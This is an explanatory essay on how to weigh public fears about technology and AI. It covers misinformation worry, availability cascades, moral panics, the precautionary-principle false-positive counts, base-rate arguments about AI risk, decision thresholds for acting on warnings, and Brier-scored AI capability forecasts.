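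Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, tested whether this effect helps explain fear of misinformation. They asked 300 people in Britain and 302 in the United States how serious a threat false news was, and how well they, their friends and family, and people in general could spot it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the British participants rated their own ability at 5.14 and that of people in general at 3.47. Across the surveys, 77% of participants thought other people were more vulnerable than themselves.

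The more vulnerable to misinformation people thought others were compared with themselves, the more they worried about it (a correlation of 0.28 in Britain and 0.30 in the United States). The other four factors tested, including dislike of new technology and a belief that the world is dangerous, were weaker predictors. Doubts about friends and family made no significant difference, so the worry was mostly about strangers. In a second pair of surveys, more worried people also said they were more willing to like and share alarming headlines about misinformation, which would help the fear spread.

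These correlations are modest. All five factors together explained only about 10% of the differences in worry, and the participants were online volunteers. The cause could also run the other way: someone who keeps reading that fake news is everywhere may conclude that other people are falling for it. Worrying about misinformation is rational if you believe that others are gullible, but that belief may be mistaken. Altay and Acerbi cite research showing that people are fairly good at recognizing false news in surveys and mostly avoid the sites that publish it.

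The third-person effect fits the fears about subliminal advertising, psychographic targeting and election deepfakes, which all involve a hidden influence on other people's minds. It doesn't draw attention to a sexual deepfake, which harms its victim even if nobody believes it.

### How a fear feeds on itself

People judge how common a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this habit can make a fear grow without new evidence. Somebody voices a worry, people who hear it find it more plausible and repeat it, and the repetition makes it more plausible still. Some join in because they assume that so many worried people must know something. Others have private doubts but join in because they don't want to seem indifferent to the victims. Activists whom Kuran and Sunstein call "availability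 entrepreneurs" try to start these cascades to advance their own causes.

One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apple trees. In 1989 an environmental group warned on national television that it could give children cancer. Many parents stopped buying apples, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar from sale. Kuran and Sunstein think the public greatly overestimated the risk. But American regulators regarded Alar as a probable cause of cancer, so the dispute was mostly about the size of the danger.

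A cascade misleads people because they count the same evidence many times. If ten newspapers quote one worried scientist, a reader may think ten sources agree. And if the experts who disagree keep quiet, the reader won't learn how many there are.

Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns sometimes do good. They propose protecting officials more from public pressure and giving the public an easily accessible database of scientific findings about risks. Both ideas would help against exaggerated fears, but neither would have helped much with sexual deepfakes in 2019. A database can't inform people about a harm that nobody has studied, and people can also take silence about a harm as evidence that it isn't serious.

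### Radio, comics and the word "panic"

In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the movies. Many consumed them, she wrote, "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink." Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, compares this with recent claims about smartphones and social media, and argues that such fears go through the same four stages each time:

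1. A new technology becomes popular, especially with children, and the public connects it with some existing social problem.
2. Politicians take up the cause, which gains them publicity, and leave it to scientists to find the answers.
3. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no theory that carries over from the previous technology.
4. Their results come too slowly to guide policy, and the public moves on to worrying about something newer.

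In 1954, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. Restrictions on comics followed, but young people's aggression remained a problem, and later critics blamed television and then video games.

Critics of the word "panic" object that it assumes the fear is exaggerated. Knowt's *Beyond Media Panics* gives a common definition of moral panic, which requires that concern exceed the objective threat, so nobody can call a fear a moral panic without first knowing how big the threat is. John Carr, a British campaigner for children's safety online, complains in *When moral panic is justified* that people use the phrase freely in the debate about children and phones.

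Orben's own account supports this objection. If the public stopped worrying about radio because television arrived, and not because researchers had shown radio to be harmless, the end of the worry doesn't show that it was mistaken. The examples of radio and comics also look quaint today, and anyone who picked cigarettes and asbestos would conclude that the people who raised alarms were usually right. The four stages describe how people react to a new technology, but they don't help a forecaster tell whether it is dangerous.

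### How real harms stay quiet

Some companies have tried to keep warnings about their products from spreading. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, write that asbestos companies were among the first to notice lung disease in their workers but did not disclose it. In the late 1970s Exxon's scientists predicted global warming very accurately, and the company kept their predictions quiet too.

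A company can also create doubt without hiding or faking anything. It can fund honest scientists who already hold views that suit it, or pay for sound research on another cause of the same harm, as Coca-Cola did with studies linking obesity to lack of exercise. Regulators may delay as long as they think experts still disagree, even if the funded scientists don't win the argument.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also describe how researchers judged Facebook's benefits and possible harms by different standards. In a study of the platform's benefits to well-being, Meta researchers accepted P values below 0.1. A later collaboration, on Facebook's effect on the 2020 election, found that votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform. The P value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, so they reported no significant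 effect. The correction was good practice, and the problem was the lenient standard in the first study. But readers of both studies could conclude that only the benefits are proven.

Industry ties are common in social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, received money from or collaborated with staff of Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 20% of the articles revealed such a tie anywhere in the text. Ties were especially common in research on how users share misinformation, and rare in research on how platforms shape what spreads. However, the study counted even one paper written with a Google employee as a tie, and it did not test whether authors with ties reached conclusions more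 favorable to the companies.

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, question reviews that rank randomized trials above other evidence, which often conclude that people worry too much about social media. A trial that pays people to leave a platform for a few weeks may not reverse the effects of years of use, and the participants still live among people who use the platform. These weaknesses matter less for election deepfakes, because most people feared a sudden deception shortly before a vote.

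Victims may also have no way to get attention for the harm. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes people who feel ignored because no study confirms what is happening to them, and others who never find out, such as a customer who doesn't know that an algorithm charges their neighbor less. A teenager with a sexual deepfake of herself may be too ashamed to report it, and if she does, her school may not tell anyone who counts such cases.

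Five years after Orben's article on panics, she and Nathan Matias of Cornell University wrote about the opposite problem in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (2025). The paper begins with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017. A London inquest blamed depression and "the negative effects of online content," while scientists were still debating whether such content harms people. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, Orben and Matias argue that technology companies leave most safety research to outside scientists, who lack money and access to the companies' data. Good evidence therefore comes too late for governments to act on it, which gives companies even less reason to pay for research. Products may also change before studies of them are finished.

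Orben and Matias suggest public registries where people can report harms, similar to those for car crashes. They also want researchers and policymakers to start testing remedies on weaker evidence than they now require, and on even weaker evidence if a company obstructs research. A registry could have revealed sexual deepfakes in schools years earlier. It would be less reliable for measuring whether a harm is growing, because reports will jump whenever the harm is in the news, even if the harm hasn't changed. A lower standard of evidence will produce more false alarms, which is acceptable if the next step is a trial of a safer design, but less so if it is a ban.

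### What warnings do to trust

A search of the five most popular American news sites in March 2021 returned 11,700 articles on deepfakes. Almost two-thirds contained words such as "threat" or "danger," though some of the results were irrelevant. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow ran the search for *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), which examines how such warnings affect the people who read them.

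In the first experiment, about 1,400 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Some of each group first read a short warning that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. On a seven-point scale, the warning raised the belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points among those who saw the deepfake and by 0.73 points among those who saw the real recording. So the warning made people more suspicious without helping them tell the deepfake from the real recording.

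The second experiment used real footage from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect abortion rights. A warning about false information raised the share of participants who thought the video was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also made participants' beliefs about Romney less accurate, lowering the share who said he had ever supported access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points.

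The effect is probably smaller in ordinary life, because the warning appeared directly above the video, while most people read about deepfakes days or weeks before they see a surprising clip. Telling people how to recognize a fake also seems much more useful than telling them to be afraid. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that short, simple lessons improved people's ability to recognize fake images by up to 13 points without reducing their trust in real ones.

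People sometimes keep using good sources even when they trust them less. In an experiment described in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung showed a randomly chosen group of its readers how hard it is to tell AI images from real ones. Their trust in news fell slightly, including their trust in the newspaper, but their daily visits to its website rose by 2.5%. Five months later, they were less likely to have canceled their subscriptions. These readers already had a newspaper they valued, so the result may not hold for people who trust no source in particular.

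Experiments also support the fear that politicians can exploit this suspicion. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) report that politicians can gain support by falsely calling a real scandal fake. Their published experiments found this benefit when people read about the scandal, but not when they watched it on video. Newer evidence suggests that the tactic may now work with video too. In a study from Würzburg, described in Holistic News' *Even a Real Recording Can Be Called a Deepfake*, people watched a genuine recording of a politician's misconduct. They rated the politician as more competent and credible after a claim that the recording was a deepfake than after an apology. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) note that there is still very little research on this question.

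### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

The best evidence on whether false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings comes from weather forecasting, where false alarms are common and easy to count. In a 2009 study, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Simmons and Sutter could not observe how people responded to warnings, and areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if people had stopped taking shelter.

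Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that a false alarm had little influence on whether residents of the Carolinas evacuated for the next hurricane. They interviewed residents in 1996, after one evacuation had proved unnecessary and a second hurricane had arrived weeks later. In a 2015 laboratory experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants were somewhat less likely to follow advice that had often been wrong. Giving them the probability of bad weather improved their decisions more than reducing the number of false alarms did.

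The effect is probably weaker for technology warnings than for weather warnings, because technology warnings come from many people, concern a new product each time, and may take years to prove right or wrong. Orben's history suggests that the public hardly learns from them, since fears about radio did not stop parents from fearing television. Officials and journalists may remember them longer. A politician who spent 2024 preparing for election deepfakes that never mattered may be slower to act on the next warning, though no study seems to have tested this.

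### What the volume of concern is worth

A forecaster can treat widespread concern as a piece of evidence, which is worth something only if harmful technologies attract more concern than harmless ones:

$$\text{odds of harm, given concern} = \text{earlier odds} \times \frac{P(\text{concern} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{concern} \mid \text{harmless})}$$

Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 10% chance of causing serious harm, or odds of 1 to 9, and that 60% of harmful technologies cause widespread concern, compared with 40% of harmless ones. Widespread concern then multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the probability to about 14%. Without widespread concern, it falls to about 7%. Nobody has measured how often harmful and harmless technologies cause concern, and the real difference could be smaller. Altay and Acerbi cite a finding that fear of misinformation in a country is unrelated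 to how much misinformation there is.

Forecasters should therefore make only a small adjustment, and make it only once. A thousand articles that repeat one company's boast or one activist's warning are no better evidence than the original claim. If an article contains a new measurement, forecasters should judge the measurement directly and ignore how many people are talking about it.

The amount of concern is more useful for predicting whether anyone will try to prevent the harm. Public alarm helped get the year-2000 repairs paid for and subliminal advertising banned, though only the repairs did much good. When concern is low, as it was about sexual deepfakes in 2019, a forecaster should expect defenders to start late.

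## What past false alarms imply about AI: base rates and their limits

Many people think that the history of technology has already answered the fears about AI. They reason as follows:

1. Most technologies that people feared turned out to be tolerable.
2. AI is one more such technology.
3. Fears about AI are therefore probably exaggerated.

Judging warnings about AI by past false alarms relies on a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases. An insurer who knows little about a new driver reasonably starts from the accident rate of similar drivers. But the insurer has good records and knows which drivers are similar. People who argue this way about AI usually lack good records of past warnings and don't know which ones are comparable.

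### People who make the argument

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" and says every earlier one was mistaken. The *New Republic* announced an age of famine in 1964, but widespread obesity followed. In the early 1970s writers thought the Earth could not support 4 billion people, but it now has 8 billion. In 2019 a pundit predicted that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, but Covid killed 7 million in three years.

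None of these three fears was about a new technology, and two of them are poor examples of false alarms. The figure of 7 million includes only deaths that governments recorded as Covid. The World Health Organization estimates almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was closer than Lewis allows. Famine receded partly because people who feared it bred and spread high-yield wheat and rice, so it was at least partly an averted harm. Lewis also exempts nuclear weapons from his rule, since he considers them the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. The rule therefore can't reassure someone who thinks AI may be a second exception.

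Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, has written about "technopanics" for more than a decade. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) apply the idea to AI, though they accept that the label does not mean a technology is harmless. They list signs of panic, such as apocalyptic language, allusions to *The Terminator* and demands for sweeping controls with no mention of their drawbacks. But someone who was right about a catastrophe might write the same way. Their stronger point is that frightened legislators may pass rules that block useful inventions.

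Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reviewed the election deepfakes of 2024, also reach a fairly calm conclusion. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Electric motors barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, because companies must build products, change how people work and satisfy regulators.

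They base this on how technologies spread, and do not claim that fears are usually wrong. Their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, points out that the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not materialized, while some harms from companion chatbots had surprised most observers.

### How often regulators acted needlessly

The best available count of false alarms covers health and the environment. For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases in which someone had accused regulators of overreacting. They found 88 and concluded that regulators had overreacted in four. Hansen and Tickner later published the full list, with a verdict on each case, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

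A case counted as a "regulatory false positive" only if regulators had suspected a risk and taken measures against it, such as a ban or a warning label. Later evidence also had to show, with at least "high confidence" (67% to 95%), that the activity did not pose that risk.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumors |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
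| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false positives have little in common, and only two of them, saccharin and food irradiation, involved fear of a technology. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu that never spread. In 1977 it required a warning label on saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats through a mechanism that seems irrelevant to humans. American regulators were reluctant for years to let companies irradiate food to kill germs, although reviews found such food safe to eat. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in case Southern corn leaf blight devastated the harvest again.

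Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between." That may be true of regulation, but a forecaster wants to know how often warnings are wrong, whether or not regulators acted on them. The fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm that reduced vaccination in Britain, yet it doesn't count as a false positive because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Some of the 11 unregulated alarms were justified, however, including the warning about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

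On these verdicts, anywhere from 5% to 53% of the 88 warnings could have been false. The low figure counts only the four accepted cases, while the high one assumes that every undecided and unregulated alarm was also false. Later findings have weakened some of the undecided warnings and supported others. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, but the UN's cancer agency concluded in 2023 that PFOA, a chemical long used in making Teflon, causes cancer in humans.

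In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) doubts some of the "real" risks too, because he thinks the researchers accepted weak evidence of danger. He objects, for example, that they treated uncertain statistical associations as proof of cause and effect, and regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. With such criteria, they could classify a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why they found so few false alarms. Cautious assumptions compound, as Nichols and Zeckhauser showed, so anyone who relies on them will rarely conclude that regulators overreacted.

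Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but they stand by their main finding. However, their test makes it easier to classify a risk as real than as false. A risk is real if there is a hazard and people or nature are exposed to it, however small the harm, but it is false only if scientists are confident that it does not exist. Acid rain counts as real because a government assessment found damage to some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, though no known damage to most forests. By this standard, the year-2000 bug was also a real risk, even though the recession that Yardeni thought likely never came. The count therefore doesn't show how many of the 88 warnings greatly exaggerated a real harm.

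### Lists of panics and lists of ignored warnings

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects warnings that people should have heeded. It covers 14 hazards, including asbestos and the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer. The first clear warning about asbestos came in 1898. A century later, the agency still expected many thousands of Europeans to die over the next 50 years from a cancer caused by the dust. It also expected thousands of extra skin cancers from ozone loss, even though governments had acted in time to avert far worse. These illnesses appear decades after exposure, so people continue to fall ill long after the exposure stops.

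The agency asked experts to find the first warnings about each hazard and trace how people responded. This is a good way to learn why warnings fail, including how companies manufactured doubt, but it starts with harms that everybody already recognizes. Someone who searches the archives for an early warning of a proven harm will usually find one. The book does not list the other health warnings of 1898, so readers can't tell how many of those were mistaken. The editors did ask industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but according to Hansen and Tickner, they received no suitable ones.

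Lewis's list has the opposite fault, because he chose fears that he thought had come to nothing. Suppose scientists and journalists issue 200 serious warnings about technology in a decade, and 40 prove right. A skeptic later lists 20 forgotten panics from the 160 that proved wrong, and an environmental agency lists 14 ignored warnings from the 40 that proved right. Both lists are accurate, but someone who reads only one will think such warnings are always wrong or always right, depending on the list, and couldn't work out from it that 20% proved right.

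Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases have a selection problem too. They came mostly from writers complaining about overreaction, so they leave out warnings everyone agrees were right. Finding 28 real risks among them strongly rebuts those writers, but it does not show what share of all warnings come true. To estimate that share, a researcher has to gather warnings regardless of how they turned out, as the sociologist Allan Mazur tried to do with American health warnings from 1948 to 1971.

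### Whether AI is one more such technology

Even a perfect count of past alarms would help only if AI resembled the technologies counted. Forecasters take a base rate from a set of past cases called a reference class, and AI could belong to many. It is a consumer product, a medium, a general-purpose technology like electricity, and in some uses a weapon.

In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) examined how much the choice of reference class affects the estimated probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, will cause human extinction by 2070. Different ways of choosing and combining reference classes gave probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas Groff concludes that past cases support concern about AGI without relying on speculation, although most of them do not make doom more likely than not.

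Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that AI risk has no useful reference class. They direct this at people who put a probability on catastrophe, but it damages Lewis's argument just as much, because without a reference class, past cases can't show that AI is safe either.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ridicules people who argue that AI will be safe because coffee was once feared and turned out to be safe. He is right that a single example proves almost nothing. But a large, fairly chosen set of examples would provide some evidence about AI if AI resembled them in the ways that matter.

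AI is more general than most of the technologies behind past false alarms. Scientists could settle most of the dispute about saccharin by finding out how it caused cancer in rats and whether the same thing could happen in people. An AI system can help someone write malware, undress a classmate in a photo or run a romance scam, and showing that one of these harms is small gives little reason to think the others are. Thompson (2026) asks in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Thompson thinks AI's effects on jobs look normal so far but its risks do not, because they emerge in ways that even its developers don't foresee.

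Speed matters because people made many past technologies tolerable by correcting them, which took time. In the early decades of the automobile, nobody held manufacturers responsible for safety, and standards developed over the following century. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict limits will hold back its progress.

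Kapoor and Narayanan accept in their 2026 reply that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, since an attacker does not have to reorganize a company first. The flood of sexualized images from Grok is an example. Kapoor and Narayanan rely instead on defenders adapting, which has some good precedents. In the 1990s the US government feared that encryption software would help criminals hide, so it restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Defenders also learned to cope with computer worms and automated tools that find software flaws.

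These cases are much closer comparisons to AI than coffee is, because criminals used the tools and society coped anyway. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers had the advantage for a while and that worms did billions of dollars of damage. If AI gave attackers a similar temporary advantage, society could tolerate more stolen passwords but not a biological attack.

### What survivors can observe

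Anyone who looks back will find that no technology has wiped out humanity, however dangerous past technologies were, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. Suppose that ten past inventions each had a 20% chance of ending the human race. The chance of surviving all ten would be only about 11%, but any historian alive afterwards would find that none of the ten had done so, just as they would if each had carried a one-in-a-million risk.

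Some philosophers reply that survival is still evidence of safety. A prisoner who survives a firing squad has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose, even though a dead prisoner could not have wondered about it. Others think the comparison fails, and the question remains open. Forecasters can avoid the question by studying events that survivors can observe, such as near misses and disasters that killed many people but not everyone.

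The problem also applies only to harms that would leave nobody to record them. The record of election deepfakes or fraud is incomplete for other reasons. And the problem can't justify a fear by itself. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act. But they add that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion, even though there would be no earlier record of one either. People who fear extinction from AI need some positive reason to think it could happen.

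### How far a run of false alarms should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a serious warning about AI a 20% chance of coming true. The forecaster holds this view loosely, as if it came from seeing five earlier warnings, one of which was right. Someone then produces a list of past warnings about technology, of which $t$ came true and $f$ were false. If AI is comparable to those technologies, Bayes' rule gives a new probability by adding the list to the original five:

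$$P(\text{warning comes true}) = \frac{1 + t}{5 + t + f}$$

With 20 false alarms and no true warnings, the probability falls from 20% to 4%. Lewis's argument would justify this drop if both of its premises were true.

Now suppose the forecaster thinks there is only an even chance that AI is comparable to the technologies on the list. If it isn't, the list says nothing about AI and the probability stays at 20%. The forecaster should average the two:

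$$0.5 \times 4\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 12\%$$

Selection bias in the list can remove the rest of the effect. If the compiler left out five warnings that came true, the correct rate for comparable technologies is 6 in 30, or 20% again. If the compiler searched only for false alarms, the list would have looked the same whatever the true rate was, so it should not change the forecaster's estimate at all.

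The starting figure of 20% is invented, and someone who starts at 2% will end up with a lower probability. A longer record would also lower the probability, and 100 fairly collected false alarms about truly similar technologies would bring it below 1%, though never to zero.

### When a warning that is probably wrong deserves action

A low probability does not settle what to do. The usual rule is to act when

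$$p \times L > C$$

where $p$ is the probability of the harm without action, $L$ is the loss that acting would prevent if the harm came, and $C$ is the cost of acting. Dividing $C$ by $L$ gives the break-even probability, above which action is worthwhile.

The swine flu program, one of the four accepted false positives, is a good test of the rule. In January 1976 a new flu virus made 12 soldiers ill at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919, and every new flu strain that experts knew of had caused a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone. By comparison, the flu pandemic of 1957 had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost the country $7 billion.

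If vaccination could have prevented a loss of $7 billion, the break-even probability was $135 million divided by $7 billion, or about 2%. Suppose that warnings of this kind are wrong 19 times out of 20. A government that acted on all 20 would spend $2.7 billion and prevent one loss of $7 billion, a net saving of $4.3 billion before counting any lives saved.

The program cost more than planned. By mid-December 1976 officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people, and the government stopped the program after 40 million vaccinations. With lawsuits and state spending, the total came to roughly $225 million. If the vaccine had also prevented only half the damage of a pandemic, 20 such programs would have cost $4.5 billion to prevent a loss of $3.5 billion. So whether the same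 warning justifies action depends on what the action costs and how well it works.

Ford also had more than two options. One of the government's vaccine advisers suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The head of the disease-control agency thought distributing it would then take too long. He had some evidence for this, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the vaccine had been given before the massive outbreaks began. But by the time vaccinations started in 1976, experiments on six British volunteers and on monkeys had suggested the virus was mild. Storing the vaccine would have let officials lower their estimate of the risk as such results came in, and might have prevented the deaths.

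A modest measure can also limit the harm from a false alarm. In the 1970s American regulators worried that nitrites in bacon could form chemicals that cause cancer, but nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. The regulators required less nitrite and the addition of vitamin C or a similar compound rather than banning nitrites, so people lost very little if the fear of cancer was exaggerated.

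Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI. They argue that estimates of a catastrophe's probability often differ by orders of magnitude, and that some restrictions could make a catastrophe more likely, for instance by leaving everyone dependent on a few companies' models. The calculation also fails if extinction is treated as an unlimited loss, because any probability above zero then justifies any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that make society more resilient however AI develops, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying experts to find flaws in hospitals' computers.

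Those are good objections to relying on a single number, but a forecaster can apply the rule without one. A precaution with a break-even probability of 1 in 100,000 is worth taking at every estimate in Freitas Groff's range. Screening DNA orders might qualify, since it would also help against attackers who never use AI. A long ban on new models would cost far more and might need a probability of several percent. That lies inside the range, so its supporters and opponents need evidence about AI itself to settle their dispute, not a count of old panics.

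## How forecasts about AI have scored

Since 2018, people have made forecasts about AI with probabilities and dates attached, and researchers have scored some whose dates have passed. Most of the scored forecasts predicted what AI would be able to do, and very few predicted harm.

### The Brier score

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions:

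$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose Ann and Ben forecast three events, and only the first one happens.

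| Event | Ann's forecast | Ann's squared gap | Ben's forecast | Ben's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (happened) | 95% | 0.0025 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Second (did not) | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Third (did not) | 5% | 0.0025 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Average | | 0.27 | | 0.23 |

Ann was almost exactly right about two of the three events, but she scores worse than both Ben and someone who said 50% each time. This is because squaring the gaps between forecasts and outcomes penalizes one confident mistake heavily.

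Good calibration alone does not produce a good score. Suppose that 20 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who gives every event 20% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a likely event from an unlikely one, and scores 0.16. Another forecaster gives 80% to 20 of the events, of which 16 happen, and 5% to the other 80, of which four happen. That forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better, lower score of 0.07.

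The score also depends on how hard the questions are. From December 2018 to December 2019, the forecasting site Metaculus ran a tournament with 100 questions about AI. According to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), the site's community averaged a Brier score of 0.146 on the questions with known answers. That is much better than 0.25, the score for giving every event a 50% chance. But if only 18% of the events happened, a forecaster who knew only that rate and gave every event an 18% chance would have scored 0.148. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* recommends comparing forecasters with one another, because even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions were easy.

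### Capability forecasts: too little, too late

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how much and how soon AI would improve. Between 2021 and 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt asked AI experts and "superforecasters," people who had done consistently well in earlier forecasting tournaments, to predict how AI would do on benchmarks, which are standard tests. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both groups guessed too low. They had thought the actual score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was very unlikely. By the second year the AI experts' predictions had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

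A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions with known answers. Four of them concerned AI milestones, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely:

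| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, these probabilities give the experts a Brier score of about 0.58 and the superforecasters about 0.82, both far worse than 0.25. However, there are only four questions, and the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them, so anyone who misjudged it would have missed all four.

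Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts, and both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. Although they underestimated some technologies, both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the actual amount was 0.01 million.

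Individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that continued the existing trend. Pooling everyone's forecasts made them much more accurate, but there was no good evidence that even the pooled forecasts beat the rule.

People who expected rapid progress have been better at predicting benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people who took an online survey about the year ahead. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They guessed too low on a test of hacking skill (62%, against an actual 82%) and too high on a test of fixing software (88%, against 80.9%).

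The forecasters' biggest error was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given the forecasters an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure would have produced only $19.2 billion. Revenue depends on how many people find a use for AI, so the forecasters underestimated adoption as well as capability.

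*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of April 2025, is the clearest example of a forecast that ran too fast. In it, AI reaches superintelligence within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75% with more data. A forecast of no progress would have been much further off.

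### The revisions of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 it asked them about METR's time-horizon test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was more than four-fifths of the rise that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

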